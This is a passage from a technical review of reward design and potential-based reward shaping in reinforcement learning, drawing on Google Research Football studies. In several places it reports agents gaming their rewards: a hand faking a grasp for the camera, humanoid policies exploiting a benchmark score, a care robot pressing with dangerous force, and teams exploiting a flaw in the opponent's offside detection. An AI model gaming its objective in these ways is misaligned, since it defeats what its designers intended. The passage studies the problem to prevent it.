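The main cause was a misunderstanding about what a reward does. Most participants (83 per cent) ranked the situations from best to worst and gave each a number to match. But the agent adds the numbers up over time, so a fairly good situation that it can stay in may be worth more than an excellent one that is hard to reach. Only 30 per cent of participants said anything to suggest they had considered this.

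Rewards chosen by trial and error also depended on the algorithm the designer was using. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions with a simple algorithm and ranked them by the agents' task scores. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost uncorrelated with the old one (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order). In a smaller test of 107 rewards with other algorithms, the plain task score was the best reward for two of them, PPO and A2C.

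These results come from one small grid world, and an hour is less time than a real project would allow. The task score is also an unusually helpful outcome reward, because the agent earns it on every step when it isn't hungry. The study is good evidence that trained people misjudge what a reward encourages, but weaker evidence on whether shaping is worth the risk when successes are rare.

Language models can now do much of the trial and error in designing rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model writes reward functions, trains an agent on each and revises them based on the results. In one example, a model wrote eight rewards for pressing a button with a robot arm, and the agents trained on them had success rates ranging from 0 to 89 per cent. Testing many candidates clearly helps, but the designer still needs a trustworthy way to pick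 the best one. The study also tested 30 refinements to such systems, many of them plausible ideas from earlier papers, and only four clearly improved the results.

In 2021, Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether a reward matches what people want. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced such a measure, which compares a person's preferences between sets of possible behaviour with those the reward implies. The measure is only as reliable as the preferences the person gives. A simpler precaution is to record the outcome separately from the total reward, as Knox and colleagues recommend. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) advises tracking each component of the reward as well.

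### Outcome rewards can be wrong too

An outcome reward can also teach the wrong behaviour, because the designer may describe the outcome badly. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm turned the red block upside down. In another case, people judged from video whether a simulated hand had grasped an object, and the agent learned to hold the hand between the camera and the object so that it looked like a grasp.

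*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found the same weakness in benchmark scores that researchers use to judge other rewards. Nine of its 67 trained policies for a simulated humanoid earned more than 75 per cent of the available score for walking or crawling. Two of the study's authors watched the recordings and rated all nine as unnatural. Two hand-written programs earned similar scores by hopping while facing backwards and by rocking in place, so the fault lay in the score rather than the training. In a simulated care task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

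*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows that such problems are hard to rule out. It considers every possible policy, including those that choose actions partly at random. Unless two rewards rank all these policies in the same order, or one reward is constant, some change of policy raises the expected return from one and lowers it from the other. This applies to imperfect outcome rewards as much as to progress rewards. Training will not necessarily find the harmful change, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that a better algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one would miss.

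Agents found ways to earn reward that the designers did not want even in football, which suits outcome rewards because the rules define a goal exactly and the simulator can count goals without error. Kurach and colleagues tried an action that let the agent switch to a different defender. The agents used it to hand players back to the simulator's built-in program instead of learning to defend, so the designers removed the action.

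Maximising the SCORING reward also differs slightly from maximising the chance of winning. Suppose a team is leading 1–0 with a minute left. If it holds the ball, it will win 1–0. If it attacks, it has a 30 per cent chance of scoring and a 20 per cent chance of conceding, with no time for a second goal. Attacking raises the expected goal difference by 0.1, and so earns more SCORING reward on average, but it lowers the chance of winning from 100 to 80 per cent. A designer who cares only about wins could reward the final result instead, but the agent would then receive only one reward per match.

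## When does shaping leave the goal unchanged?

In Klassen's example of four positions in a row, charging the agent 3 points for every step back removes almost all of the profit from going back and forth. Ng, Harada and Russell turned this repair into a general method in 1999. The designer gives every state s a score, its potential Φ(s), and rewards the agent for changes in that score. A move from s to s′ earns the extra reward

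F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's example, the potential would be 3 points per position. Without the γ in the formula, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 that gains 3 points and loses them one step later would still be 0.03 ahead, because the later loss is discounted. To remove this profit, γ must be the agent's own discount factor.

### Why the payments cancel

Take an episode of three moves through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. After discounting, the extra rewards are:

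- first move: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- second move: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- third move: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives the result for an episode of any length n:

shaped return = original return + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential of the final state is zero, the shaped return is the original return minus Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't affect where an episode starts, so any such potential, even a badly chosen one, changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount. The order of the policies and the gaps between them therefore stay the same. For example, a policy whose expected return is 0.05 below the best without shaping is also 0.05 below the best with it.

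Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that if an extra reward for moves between states is not a difference in potential, it will make a worse policy look best in some tasks, though not necessarily in the one at hand. The penalty for stepping off the invisible path, for example, did not change the best policy, although no potential produces it. Grześ adds that a designer who knows the probability that each action leads to each state can find other safe rewards. In a task that never ends, any extra reward is safe if its average is the same for every action in every state. Nobody knows those probabilities for a football match, so in practice a potential is the only form that is safe without further checking.

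### Dribble or pass, with a potential

CHECKPOINT favoured dribbling over passing, and a potential can correct this. As before, the team has collected six of the ten checkpoint rewards, and the drill ends when the team scores or loses the ball. Let Φ be 0.1 times the number of checkpoint rewards collected so far, and zero once the drill ends. Rewards are not discounted.

| | Dribble | Pass |
|---|---|---|
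| Expected reward for goals | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Rise in potential from four new regions | +0.4 | 0 |
| Fall in potential when the drill ends | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.3 |

Either way, the team loses the 0.6 it had built up, so the two values are 0.1 − 0.6 and 0.3 − 0.6. Passing is better by 0.2, the same margin as when only goals are rewarded.

CHECKPOINT is almost potential-based shaping. Without discounting, each reward during play exactly equals the rise in the potential above, including the lump sum for a first goal, which raises the potential to 1. But the simulator does not subtract the final potential when the episode ends. This leaves a term equal to 0.1 times the number of regions collected, which depends on how the team played. This term is the 0.4 that made a failed dribble look better than a failed pass.

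The leftover also explains why passing was the better choice again in a full match. If the team is certain to collect all ten regions before the match ends, the leftover is always 1, and Grześ shows that without discounting, a final potential doesn't change the best policy if it is the same for every ending. With discounting, CHECKPOINT departs from the formula in another way, because its payments contain no γ. If they followed the formula with γ = 0.993, a team that had collected six regions would lose 0.0042 in reward on every step without further progress.

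A designer could repair CHECKPOINT by subtracting, on the last step of the episode, all the checkpoint reward the team had collected. The state would also have to record which regions the team had collected, since the potential depends on them. The reward for OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 program covered in "Should progress rewards go to individual players or to the whole team?", resembles a potential even less closely than CHECKPOINT does.

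### Where the episode stops

Ng, Harada and Russell did not deal with the potential of final states, and Grześ gives an example in which it changes the agent's preference. An agent can end the episode in one of two states. The first earns nothing and has a potential of 1,000, while the second earns 100 and has a potential of 10. The state before them has a potential of zero. With shaping, entering the first state earns 1,000γ and entering the second earns 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the worthless state for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

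The potential has to be zero wherever an episode stops, even if it stops only because time has run out. If another episode passes through the same state and continues, the state can keep its usual potential there. Cancelling the extra reward on the last move does not solve the problem, because the potentials of the states just before that move could differ in the same way.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding the same constant to every reward is equivalent to using a constant potential, so it does not change the best policy in a task that never ends. In an episodic task, however, the final potential must be zero, so adding the constant can change the best policy. For example, a small bonus on every step gives the agent a reason to delay reaching the goal.

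### A head start for the agent's estimates

Payments that cancel over the episode can still help, because many algorithms adjust their estimate for a move straight after making it, long before the cancelling payments arrive. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, worked out the effect for Q-learning. This algorithm keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from each action in each state. After each move, it shifts the estimate by a fraction of the error

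r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where r is the reward and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state.

Given the same experiences, an agent that receives potential-based shaping makes the same adjustments throughout training as an unshaped agent that starts with every estimate raised by Φ(s). For the shaped agent, the extra reward adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the error. For the unshaped agent, the raised estimates add the same amount, because the estimate for s′ is higher by Φ(s′) and the estimate for s is higher by Φ(s). The two agents' estimates therefore always differ by Φ(s), but this difference is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect which action looks best.

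For Q-learning, a fixed potential amounts to a set of initial value estimates that experience gradually overwrites. When the task has discrete states, Wiewiora recommends entering these estimates directly in the Q-table. Shaping is often more convenient with a neural network, which has no such table.

The comparison also shows how a potential can slow learning. When an agent has to find a goal, search time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the starting estimates are too low. In a deterministic task with high starting estimates, search time grows only polynomially, because every untried action looks worth trying.

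### A correct aim does not guarantee fast learning

The guarantee is about which policies are best, but a training run may end long before the agent finds one. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning without limit by steering exploration away from the useful parts of the task.

Even with a perfect potential, shaping can fail if Q-learning starts from unsuitable estimates. Müller and Kudenko set Φ(s) to V*(s), the return a perfect player would get from each state, in a 25-by-25 grid where the agent started in one corner and earned a reward only for reaching the opposite one. With this potential, the best action always earns zero in total and every other action earns less, so the agent should find the route easily. But when the estimates all started at 1 or all at −1, Q-learning had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps.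 Starting at 1 made every untried action look better than the correct one, so the agent had to try everything. Starting at −1 made whichever action it tried first look good, so it tended to repeat that action even if it was wrong. When the estimates started at zero, the agent progressed quickly at first but was slow to settle on a final route, and an offset of 0.01 fixed this.

Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to shift the potential by a constant in all states except final ones, which has the same effect as changing the starting estimates. The shift can backfire in short episodes, because it makes all endings look attractive or all look unattractive, whether or not the agent reached the goal.

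They also derive limits on the size of the potential. Suppose that reaching a goal gives a reward of 1, everything else gives 0 and the estimates start at zero. A move that reaches the goal from state s then has a shaped reward of 1 − Φ(s), which should be above the initial estimate of zero. A move that ends the episode in failure has a shaped reward of −Φ(s), which should be below it. The potential should therefore lie strictly between 0 and 1. The football potential of 0.1 per region falls just outside this range, because a team that has collected all ten regions would receive 1 − 1 = 0 for scoring. At 0.09 per region, it would receive 0.1.

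Discounting can also make shaping penalise small improvements. When the potential is positive, a small enough improvement brings a negative shaping reward, because the factor γ takes away more than the improvement adds. For example, a potential might rise evenly from 0 at a team's own end of a 100-metre pitch to 1 at the other. With γ = 0.993 and ten steps a second, a player 60 metres up the pitch would have to carry the ball forward at more than about 4 metres per second to receive a positive shaping reward. Learning would still lead to the right policy in the end, but the immediate feedback would discourage a slower advance.

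### Why a team can learn something different

When several agents learn together, each one's best policy depends on what the others do, so there may be no single best policy to preserve. The usual substitute is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that potential-based shaping preserves these equilibria.

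The proof uses the same cancellation. If all players but one have fixed policies, the remaining player faces a single-agent task. Shaping changes that player's return by the same amount whichever policy it chooses, so its best response to the others stays the same. This is true of every player, however many of them receive shaping.

However, a team may have several equilibria, and some may be much better than others. A football team might settle on short passes or long ones, and no player could improve the team's results by switching style alone. Shaping changes what the agents try early on, so it can change which equilibrium they reach.

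Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this in a small game for two agents. The first agent chooses between a safe option, which gives a reward of 9, and a risky one. If it chooses the risky one, both agents then choose between actions a and b, and they get 10 if they match and −10 if they don't. The three equilibria are playing safe, matching on a and matching on b. Devlin and Kudenko ran 100 trials of 100,000 episodes for each reward.

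Without shaping, the agents learned to match, which is the best result, 72 per cent of the time. With a potential that rose towards matching, they did so 100 per cent of the time, and after 2,000 episodes they were more likely to match than the unshaped agents ever became. With a potential that rose towards mismatching, they never learned to match or mismatch. They settled on the safe option in about 10,000 episodes, while unshaped agents took 29,000 to settle. The misleading potential probably made the risky option look bad by leading the agents into mismatches.

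The researchers also tried rewards that did not come from a potential, including a reward of 30 for entering the mismatch state. These agents learned to mismatch and received the −10 every time. This shows the value of the guarantee in a team, since a bad potential lowered the agents' score by one point per episode, while an unrestricted reward lowered it by twenty.

The team guarantee also requires the potential to be zero when the episode ends, which Devlin and Kudenko did not consider. Grześ used the same game to show that if the episode stops in the mismatch state and that state has a large enough potential, mismatching becomes a new equilibrium.

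### Keepaway and takeaway

Devlin and Kudenko's game has only six states. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, 2013) reports experiments on something closer to football, using the RoboCup football simulator. A team of keepers tries to keep the ball in a small square area while a smaller team of takers tries to win it. Only one team learned at a time, against opponents that followed fixed rules, and Devlin repeated each experiment 30 times.

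In keepaway, three learning keepers faced two takers on a pitch of 20 by 20 metres. The keepers learned where to move when they didn't have the ball, and fixed rules controlled whichever keeper had it. Each keeper received a reward equal to the time between its choices and a penalty of 50 when the team lost the ball. The potential was the sum of the distances between the keeper closest to the ball and each of the other two, which encouraged the team to spread out.

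Devlin tried two ways of describing the state to the keepers. With one, the shaped team learned to keep the ball for significantly longer than the unshaped team (p = 1 × 10⁻⁸, the probability of a gap at least that large by luck alone), but took about as long to learn. With the other, the shaped team learned faster and also kept the ball longer in the end, but the evidence that it kept the ball longer was much weaker (p = 0.07).

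In takeaway, the takers learned and the keepers followed fixed rules. Each taker repeatedly chose whether to tackle the keeper with the ball or mark another keeper. *Multi-Agent, Reward Shaping for RoboCup KeepAway* (Devlin, Grześ and Kudenko, 2011) reports that even without shaping, two takers playing against three keepers on the smallest pitch won the ball in 4.8 seconds on average. The best earlier learning takers needed 5.8 seconds, and the standard takers with fixed rules needed about 15.

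The table compares takers that received a potential for spreading out with these unshaped takers.

| Takers v keepers | Pitch (metres) | Effect of the potential for spreading out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 v 3 | 20 × 20, 30 × 30 | No significant difference |
| 2 v 3 | 40 × 40 | Better at first, level after two hours of training, worse after eight |
| 2 v 3 | 50 × 50 | Better for about eight hours, then level |
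| 3 v 4 | 40 × 40, 50 × 50 | Better final play |
| 4 v 5 | 40 × 40, 50 × 50 | Faster learning and better final play |

Shaping helped most in the largest games, where an unshaped team had the most to learn. The exception was the game of two takers against three keepers at 40 by 40 metres. Shaping sped up early learning there and would have looked successful after an hour of training, but the team ended with a worse policy than it learned without shaping (p < 0.005).

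Devlin also tried encouraging one taker to tackle and the rest to mark. This helped two takers on the 50-metre pitch but worked less well for larger teams. With two or more markers, each kept switching between opponents, because the potential rewarded marking without favouring any particular opponent.

These experiments are good evidence that a potential can make a team's final play better or worse. They are weaker evidence about equilibria, because the teams may not have finished learning. Devlin also chose the strength of the shaping by trial and error and compared several kinds of takers with separate statistical tests, which makes a chance finding more likely. This risk matters little for the largest differences, such as that for three takers at 40 by 40 metres (p = 3 × 10⁻⁸), but more for borderline ones.

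### Potentials that change during training

A fixed potential needs a designer who knows in advance which states are promising. Learning the potential during training avoids this, but then the score of a state can change between one visit and the next. Devlin and Kudenko, in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the guarantee to this case. Bahrpeyma writes the extra reward as

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

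where k counts the versions of the potential. The terms still cancel if the agent enters and leaves each state under the same version. Wiewiora's equivalence no longer holds, though, because a potential that keeps changing is not just a set of opening guesses.

Modern algorithms make this harder because they store old experiences and learn from them repeatedly. A stored reward may come from an outdated version of the potential. Bahrpeyma finds little theory on how changing potentials interact with stored experience or with neural networks.

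Potentials can also depend on the action, as in Devlin's advice to tackle or mark, but the guarantee is then easier to lose. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts how Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method in 2015 for converting any extra reward into a potential over states, actions and time. In 2022, Behboudian and colleagues showed that this conversion can change the best policy. Their own method gradually shrinks the extra reward to zero by the end of training.

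### Building potentials automatically

Early attempts to automate the design of potentials started from plans. In *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Devlin and Kudenko generated potentials for teams from descriptions of each action's preconditions and effects, which people still had to write.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) presents a method that needs only a short description of the goal. The method shows pairs of images from the agent's attempts to a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, and asks which image is closer to the goal. A neural network learns from the answers to score each image. The method maps this score to a range of 0 to 0.9, below the reward of 1 for success, and sets it to zero at the end of an episode. Whenever the network improves,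 the method recalculates the extra rewards for all stored experience.

They tested it on seven tasks for simulated robot arms, such as opening a window or a microwave, and compared four rewards:

- the sparse reward, which paid 1 for each step on which the object was in its goal position
- a dense reward that people had designed for the task, using exact positions
- the sparse reward plus the learned score itself, as an ordinary added reward
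- the sparse reward plus the learned score as a potential

Every agent was evaluated only on its return from the sparse reward, so collecting extra rewards could not improve its result. The main comparison covered five of the tasks, with five training runs each. In all five, agents learned faster with the potential than with the sparse reward alone. Agents with only the sparse reward either reached the goal by luck and then learned quickly, or never reached it and learned nothing. Adding the score directly to the reward worked about as well as the potential in two tasks, but in the other three, the vision-language model's mistakes led agents to worse policies.

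In the button-pressing task, agents reached the best policy sooner with the learned potential than with the hand-designed dense reward, even though the hand-designed reward uses information that the vision-language model doesn't have and is complete from the start. Müller and Kudenko attribute the difference to the hand-designed reward, which is not a potential and can lead to worse policies.

The model picked the right image only 59 per cent of the time for the button and 75 per cent for the microwave. Always naming the same position would have been right 49.5 per cent of the time, and the model did no better than that in the two tasks outside the main comparison, opening a drawer and opening a door. In those two tasks, the potential still improved slightly on the sparse reward but fell well short of the hand-designed one.

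To find out how much wrong answers matter, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program that gave correct answers at a chosen rate, and ran the door task 20 times at each rate. Agents learned faster when more of the answers were correct. When most answers were wrong, agents tended to start out worse than with the sparse reward. But they learned the task even when every answer was wrong, and eventually did better than agents without shaping, perhaps because the misleading potential made them explore. With an ordinary added reward based on the same wrong answers, they probably would not have learned the task.

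Text-based agents are a less straightforward case. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *World Potential Model*, tested how well general-purpose models judge an agent's progress in simulated household and science tasks. Given two situations from the same task, the models picked the more advanced one 93 per cent of the time on average, against 50 per cent for guessing. The method turns such judgements into a potential by matching each situation to a milestone in an ordered list, built from the task description and one successful example. The models chose the correct milestone 75 per cent of the time.

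Agents trained with this potential succeeded more often than agents trained on outcomes alone in every configuration the researchers compared. The learning algorithm adds up rewards over the rest of the attempt instead of updating an estimate after each move, so with a standard potential the intermediate terms would cancel and contribute nothing. Zhao and colleagues prevent this by discounting the return more steeply than the γ in the shaping formula. Progress along the way then affects the return, but the method loses the exact guarantee because its proof requires those terms to cancel.

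## Which reward works better in Google Research Football?

In most published comparisons, teams trained with CHECKPOINT added to SCORING played better than teams trained on goals alone, and the gain was largest in full matches. But one common algorithm gained little from the extra reward in 2019, teams trained on goals alone beat the hardest built-in opponent in eleven-a-side matches in 2023, and by 2026 some new methods could learn short exercises without a progress reward from the designer. Better results also didn't always mean better teamwork, because a single good dribbler can exploit weaknesses in the built-in opponent.

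### The 2019 benchmark

Kurach and colleagues compared the two rewards when they released the simulator. Their agents played full eleven-a-side matches, controlling one player at a time while fixed rules moved the teammates. The built-in opponent came in three strengths, which differ in how quickly it reacts and makes decisions. The agents were trained with three algorithms. PPO and IMPALA adjust the policy directly. Ape-X DQN, a version of DQN that collects experience in many simulators at once, learns the value of each action.

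Every learning algorithm has settings, such as the size of its updates, and the best settings for one reward may be poor for another. Kurach and colleagues therefore tuned each algorithm separately for each reward. They tried 100 combinations of settings against the easy opponent, with three training runs each, then used the best combination for five new runs against each opponent. Each cell in the table gives the average goal difference per match with SCORING alone, then with CHECKPOINT added.

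| Algorithm and training steps | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 20 million | 0.05 → 6.23 | −0.74 → 0.38 | −1.32 → −1.25 |
| PPO, 50 million | 0.09 → 8.71 | −0.84 → 1.11 | −1.39 → −0.75 |
| IMPALA, 20 million | −0.01 → −1.00 | −0.89 → −1.86 | −1.38 → −2.24 |
| IMPALA, 500 million | 5.14 → 12.83 | −0.36 → 5.54 | −0.47 → 3.15 |
| DQN, 20 million | −1.17 → −1.15 | −1.63 → −2.04 | −2.12 → −2.22 |
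| DQN, 500 million | 8.16 → 7.06 | 2.01 → 2.18 | 0.27 → 1.20 |

After 500 million steps with rewards only for goals, IMPALA still lost narrowly to the medium and hard opponents. With CHECKPOINT, it beat the medium opponent by about five and a half goals and the hard one by about three. CHECKPOINT also helped PPO a great deal against the easy opponent within 20 million steps, but PPO still lost to the hard one after 50 million. CHECKPOINT probably didn't distort IMPALA's play against the easy opponent much, since the added rewards are small compared with a winning margin of almost 13 goals.

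DQN barely changed against the easy and medium opponents. The five runs varied enough that chance could explain the fall from 8.16 to 7.06. The gain against the hard opponent is clearer. Kurach and colleagues conclude that a team needs CHECKPOINT to achieve a positive score there. DQN scored 0.27 without it, but the standard deviation between runs was 0.56, so that score is too close to zero to be evidence against their conclusion.

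The study does not explain why DQN gained less, but two features of the set-up may have helped it learn from goals alone. DQN stores its experience and can learn from the same rare goal many times. Its tuned discount factor was also higher, at 0.999 compared with 0.993 for IMPALA, so it gave more weight to distant goals and had less need of earlier rewards. The study did not test either explanation.

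After 20 million steps, IMPALA did about a goal worse with CHECKPOINT than without it against all three opponents. This may be due more to the tuning than to the reward. Kurach and colleagues chose IMPALA's settings by its results after 500 million steps, and the settings they chose for CHECKPOINT put about 170 times as much weight on keeping the policy random as the settings without it. Extra randomness often makes early play worse while the agent explores. They chose PPO's settings by its results after 50 million steps, and PPO benefited from CHECKPOINT much earlier.

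Kurach and colleagues also trained PPO and IMPALA on 11 short exercises, and the choice of reward made only a minor difference. Both algorithms solved the empty-goal exercises within a million steps under either reward, and most of the others took between 5 million and 50 million. Many of the exercises start with the attackers close to goal, so even an agent early in training sometimes scores. But the comparison for PPO is rough because its published CHECKPOINT results on these exercises came from an older version of the simulator.

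### Training every outfield player

In 2023, Song and colleagues repeated the comparison with each outfield player as a separate agent and a reward shared by the whole team. They used six exercises: two with a pair of attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper, one with three attackers against the same defence, a corner kick and two counter-attacks. On average across five algorithms related to PPO, teams trained with CHECKPOINT won more often and more consistently in all six exercises. The same was true in most cases for individual algorithms.

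Song and colleagues suggest that CHECKPOINT guides players towards the opponent's goal, so they spend less time on unproductive exploration. The 2019 experiments found small differences between the rewards, and several changes to the experiment could explain why Song and colleagues' results differ. They trained more learners together, which makes it harder to work out who contributed to a goal. Their exercises also ran for 10 to 30 million steps, compared with 50 million in 2019, so a slow learner had less time to catch up. Their listed settings vary by algorithm and exercise but not by reward. If they chose those settings with CHECKPOINT switched on, the teams without it were at a disadvantage.

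Song and colleagues also left QMIX and QPLEX out of the comparison of rewards because the two algorithms did poorly on the harder exercises. Both learn the values of actions, as DQN does, and this kind of algorithm gained least from CHECKPOINT in 2019. The 2023 results therefore cannot show whether such algorithms need CHECKPOINT less than others.

The teams trained on goals alone also started with some knowledge of football. In every run, Song and colleagues blocked actions that are rarely sensible, such as shooting from far outside the penalty area or attempting a pass while the other team has the ball. This makes an untrained team more likely to score by luck, without changing the reward.

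### Why five-a-side teams stopped attacking

The choice of reward mattered most in five-a-side matches. With the CHECKPOINT reward, all five PPO-related algorithms won at least 95 per cent of their matches against the built-in opponent. Song and colleagues could not easily train a winning team when they rewarded only goals. The players learned to keep the ball among themselves without moving forward or attacking.

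Song and colleagues attribute this to early experience. A beginner rarely finds a way to score but often concedes, so it learns mainly that losing the ball is bad. Some invented numbers show why the habit is hard to break. Suppose an attack by a weak team has a 5 per cent chance of producing a goal and a 10 per cent chance of ending in a goal for the opponent. With SCORING, attacking has an expected reward of 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05, while safely keeping the ball has an expected reward of 0. Keeping the ball is therefore the better choice until the team gets better at attacking, which it can't do without practising attacks.

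CHECKPOINT gives the team a reason to attack. If the attack reaches just one new region before it fails, the extra 0.1 raises its value from −0.05 to 0.05. The team can earn this reward again in every match, and in doing so it learns to bring the ball to places from which it can score.

Eleven-a-side teams suffered less from this problem. Song and colleagues think a team with ten learning players instead of four is more likely to score by chance. They expect the problem to return against much stronger opponents. This fits the invented example, since a stronger opponent stops more attacks and punishes the failed ones more.

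### Reducing the penalty for conceding

A designer can also make attacking worthwhile by penalising failure less. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios*, tried this in eleven-a-side matches against the built-in opponent at its highest difficulty. By default they rewarded only goals, because they found this was enough to beat the opponent. Their teams reached an 80 per cent win rate in about 16 hours of training, or about 5 hours on their largest system.

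In 2019, IMPALA failed to beat a slightly weaker opponent after 500 million steps when rewarded only for goals, but the 2023 experiments differed in many ways besides the algorithm. The 2023 teams controlled all ten outfield players and had some actions blocked, as in the benchmark. They also received a fuller description of the game, including each player's position relative to the ball and to other players. When Song and colleagues used the simulator's standard list of 115 numbers instead, the teams performed terribly. An agent can therefore fail to learn from goals alone because of what it observes, as well as because it rarely scores.

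Training was also faster and steadier with a discount factor of γ = 1 than with 0.995 or 0.99. Song and colleagues ended each stretch of training data when either team scored, so with no discounting, the value of a state is the chance that the team will score the next goal minus the chance that it will concede it.

Four training runs at γ = 0.995 differed only in their random seed, and in one of them the team never learned to beat the opponent. Song and colleagues repeated that run with penalties for conceding smaller than the original 1, and the team learned to win. It learned fastest with a penalty of 0.2. In the earlier example, a penalty of 0.2 raises the value of an attack to 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.03, so even a weak team should attack.

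Song and colleagues attribute the failed run to its value estimates, which swung widely during a match and became increasingly pessimistic. As a result, the team avoided any situation that might lead to a goal against it. Early matches went badly, which reinforced the pessimism. Reducing the penalty solved the problem, but limiting how far the estimates could move in one update did not.

They also offer a second explanation, which limits what the result can show. Rushing forward against this opponent often wins the ball back by catching its attackers offside, so a team loses little by ignoring the danger of conceding. A team with no penalty for conceding also reached a high win rate. Removing that penalty might be a serious mistake against an opponent that punished such attacks.

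The evidence comes from one failed seed at one discount factor. Any change to the reward soon makes a run diverge from the original, even with the same seed, so some of the improvement could be luck. Several smaller penalties also worked, which makes luck less likely, but repeating the test on many seeds would have been more convincing.

Still, the experiment shows that a reward can accurately reflect the result of a match and yet be poor for training a beginner. A penalty of 1 for conceding a goal is right if the designer cares about goal difference, but it can discourage the attempts from which a team would learn to score. With a smaller penalty, the team is no longer trained to maximise goal difference. If the penalty is 0.2, an attack with a 3 per cent chance of scoring and a 10 per cent chance of conceding earns an average reward of 0.01, although it lowers the team's goal difference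 by an average of 0.07. The designer would need to restore the full penalty later to remove this bias.

### Winning with one attacker

Both 2023 studies looked at how the winning teams played. In the benchmark's full matches, Song and colleagues found that all the algorithms learned similar tactics. One player dribbled through the weak point in the defence and shot, while teammates mostly served as decoys. When the opponent had the ball, the trained team's defenders moved up the pitch together to leave the opposing attackers offside.

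This worked so well because the built-in opponent sometimes fails to detect offside, as Song and colleagues observed in the eleven-a-side study. A player is offside if a teammate plays the ball forward to him when he is already behind the defence. The learned team sent all its outfield players into the opponent's half, won a free kick for offside, passed to a teammate and charged at the goal.

The benchmark teams learned with the CHECKPOINT reward and the teams in the eleven-a-side study learned from goals alone, but they ended up playing in much the same way. The opponent seems to have influenced their style more than the choice of reward did.

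Another experiment in the eleven-a-side study supports this. Song and colleagues trained a series of teams, each against a mixture of the earlier teams and the built-in opponent, with small extra rewards that included one for defending closely. The teams returned to the same charging style whichever extra rewards they received. The sixteenth team kept two players back to defend and lost to the built-in opponent, while the seventeenth gave up defending and beat it. Defending was less effective because the built-in opponent could score against a half-trained defence but handled the offside trick badly.

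Changing the opponent worked better. Against a team that pressed hard for the ball, new teams easily learned to pass even when Song and colleagues only rewarded goals and penalised conceding. A player under pressure from several opponents can't dribble far, so passing becomes the best way to keep the attack going. The section "Can teamwork be rewarded directly?" covers rewarding players for passes and assists.

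Players also learned to pass in the short exercises. In the benchmark, a player next to a defender passed to an unmarked teammate in the middle, who shot. With three attackers against one defender, the player in the centre passed to one of the wings. At corners, a player moved into space for a high pass, and in counter-attacks several passes took the ball to the wingers. But the starting positions in these exercises favour passing, and an episode ends as soon as the team loses the ball. The same algorithms passed less in full matches, where they had found an easier strategy that worked.

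### What does a win rate show about cooperation?

A team with a high win rate against one opponent may be winning through teamwork, one good player or a fault in the opponent's program, and you can't tell which from the win rate alone. In the 2024 conference version of their benchmark paper, Song and colleagues called the strategy that beat the strongest built-in opponent "far from being robust".

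Even as a measure of strength, the result may not hold against other opponents. Kurach and colleagues trained an agent, A, that beat the medium built-in opponent by an average of 4.25 goals. They then trained a second agent, B, against a fixed copy of A. B beat A by 11.93 goals but lost to the built-in opponent by 0.27, so its skill against A did not carry over.

The charging teams cooperated in some ways. A decoy run helps the player with the ball, and the offside trick fails if one defender stays behind. But in the main experiments all the players shared one neural network, which could have learned a general rule to run forward without learning to respond to teammates. Testing the players with unfamiliar teammates would help show whether they had learned to respond to one another, since players that had should adapt better.

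Another approach is to measure how much learned teammates add. In the exercise with three attackers against one defender, Kurach and colleagues let IMPALA control one, two or all three attackers, while fixed rules moved the rest. After 5 million steps, the average scores with one, two and three learned attackers were 0.38, 0.17 and 0.26, so extra learned players seemed to slow early progress. After 50 million steps, the scores were 0.68, 0.81 and 0.86, so the learned attackers eventually did better than the rule-based ones they replaced. This is more direct evidence of useful teamwork than a win rate, though better individual play could account for part of the gain.

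### Learning from goals alone in 2025 and 2026

The 2019 and 2023 results depend on the algorithms of the time, and newer algorithms are better at learning the short exercises from goals alone. Zhao, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained teams with SCORING on three of these exercises in *Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, EMTC, adds a memory of past successes to an existing algorithm. The table compares the win rates of two algorithms, CDS and QPLEX, when each is used alone, combined with an earlier memory method called EMU, and combined with EMTC. It also includes QMIX.

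| Method | Three attackers v one defender | Easy counter-attack | Hard counter-attack |
|---|---|---|---|
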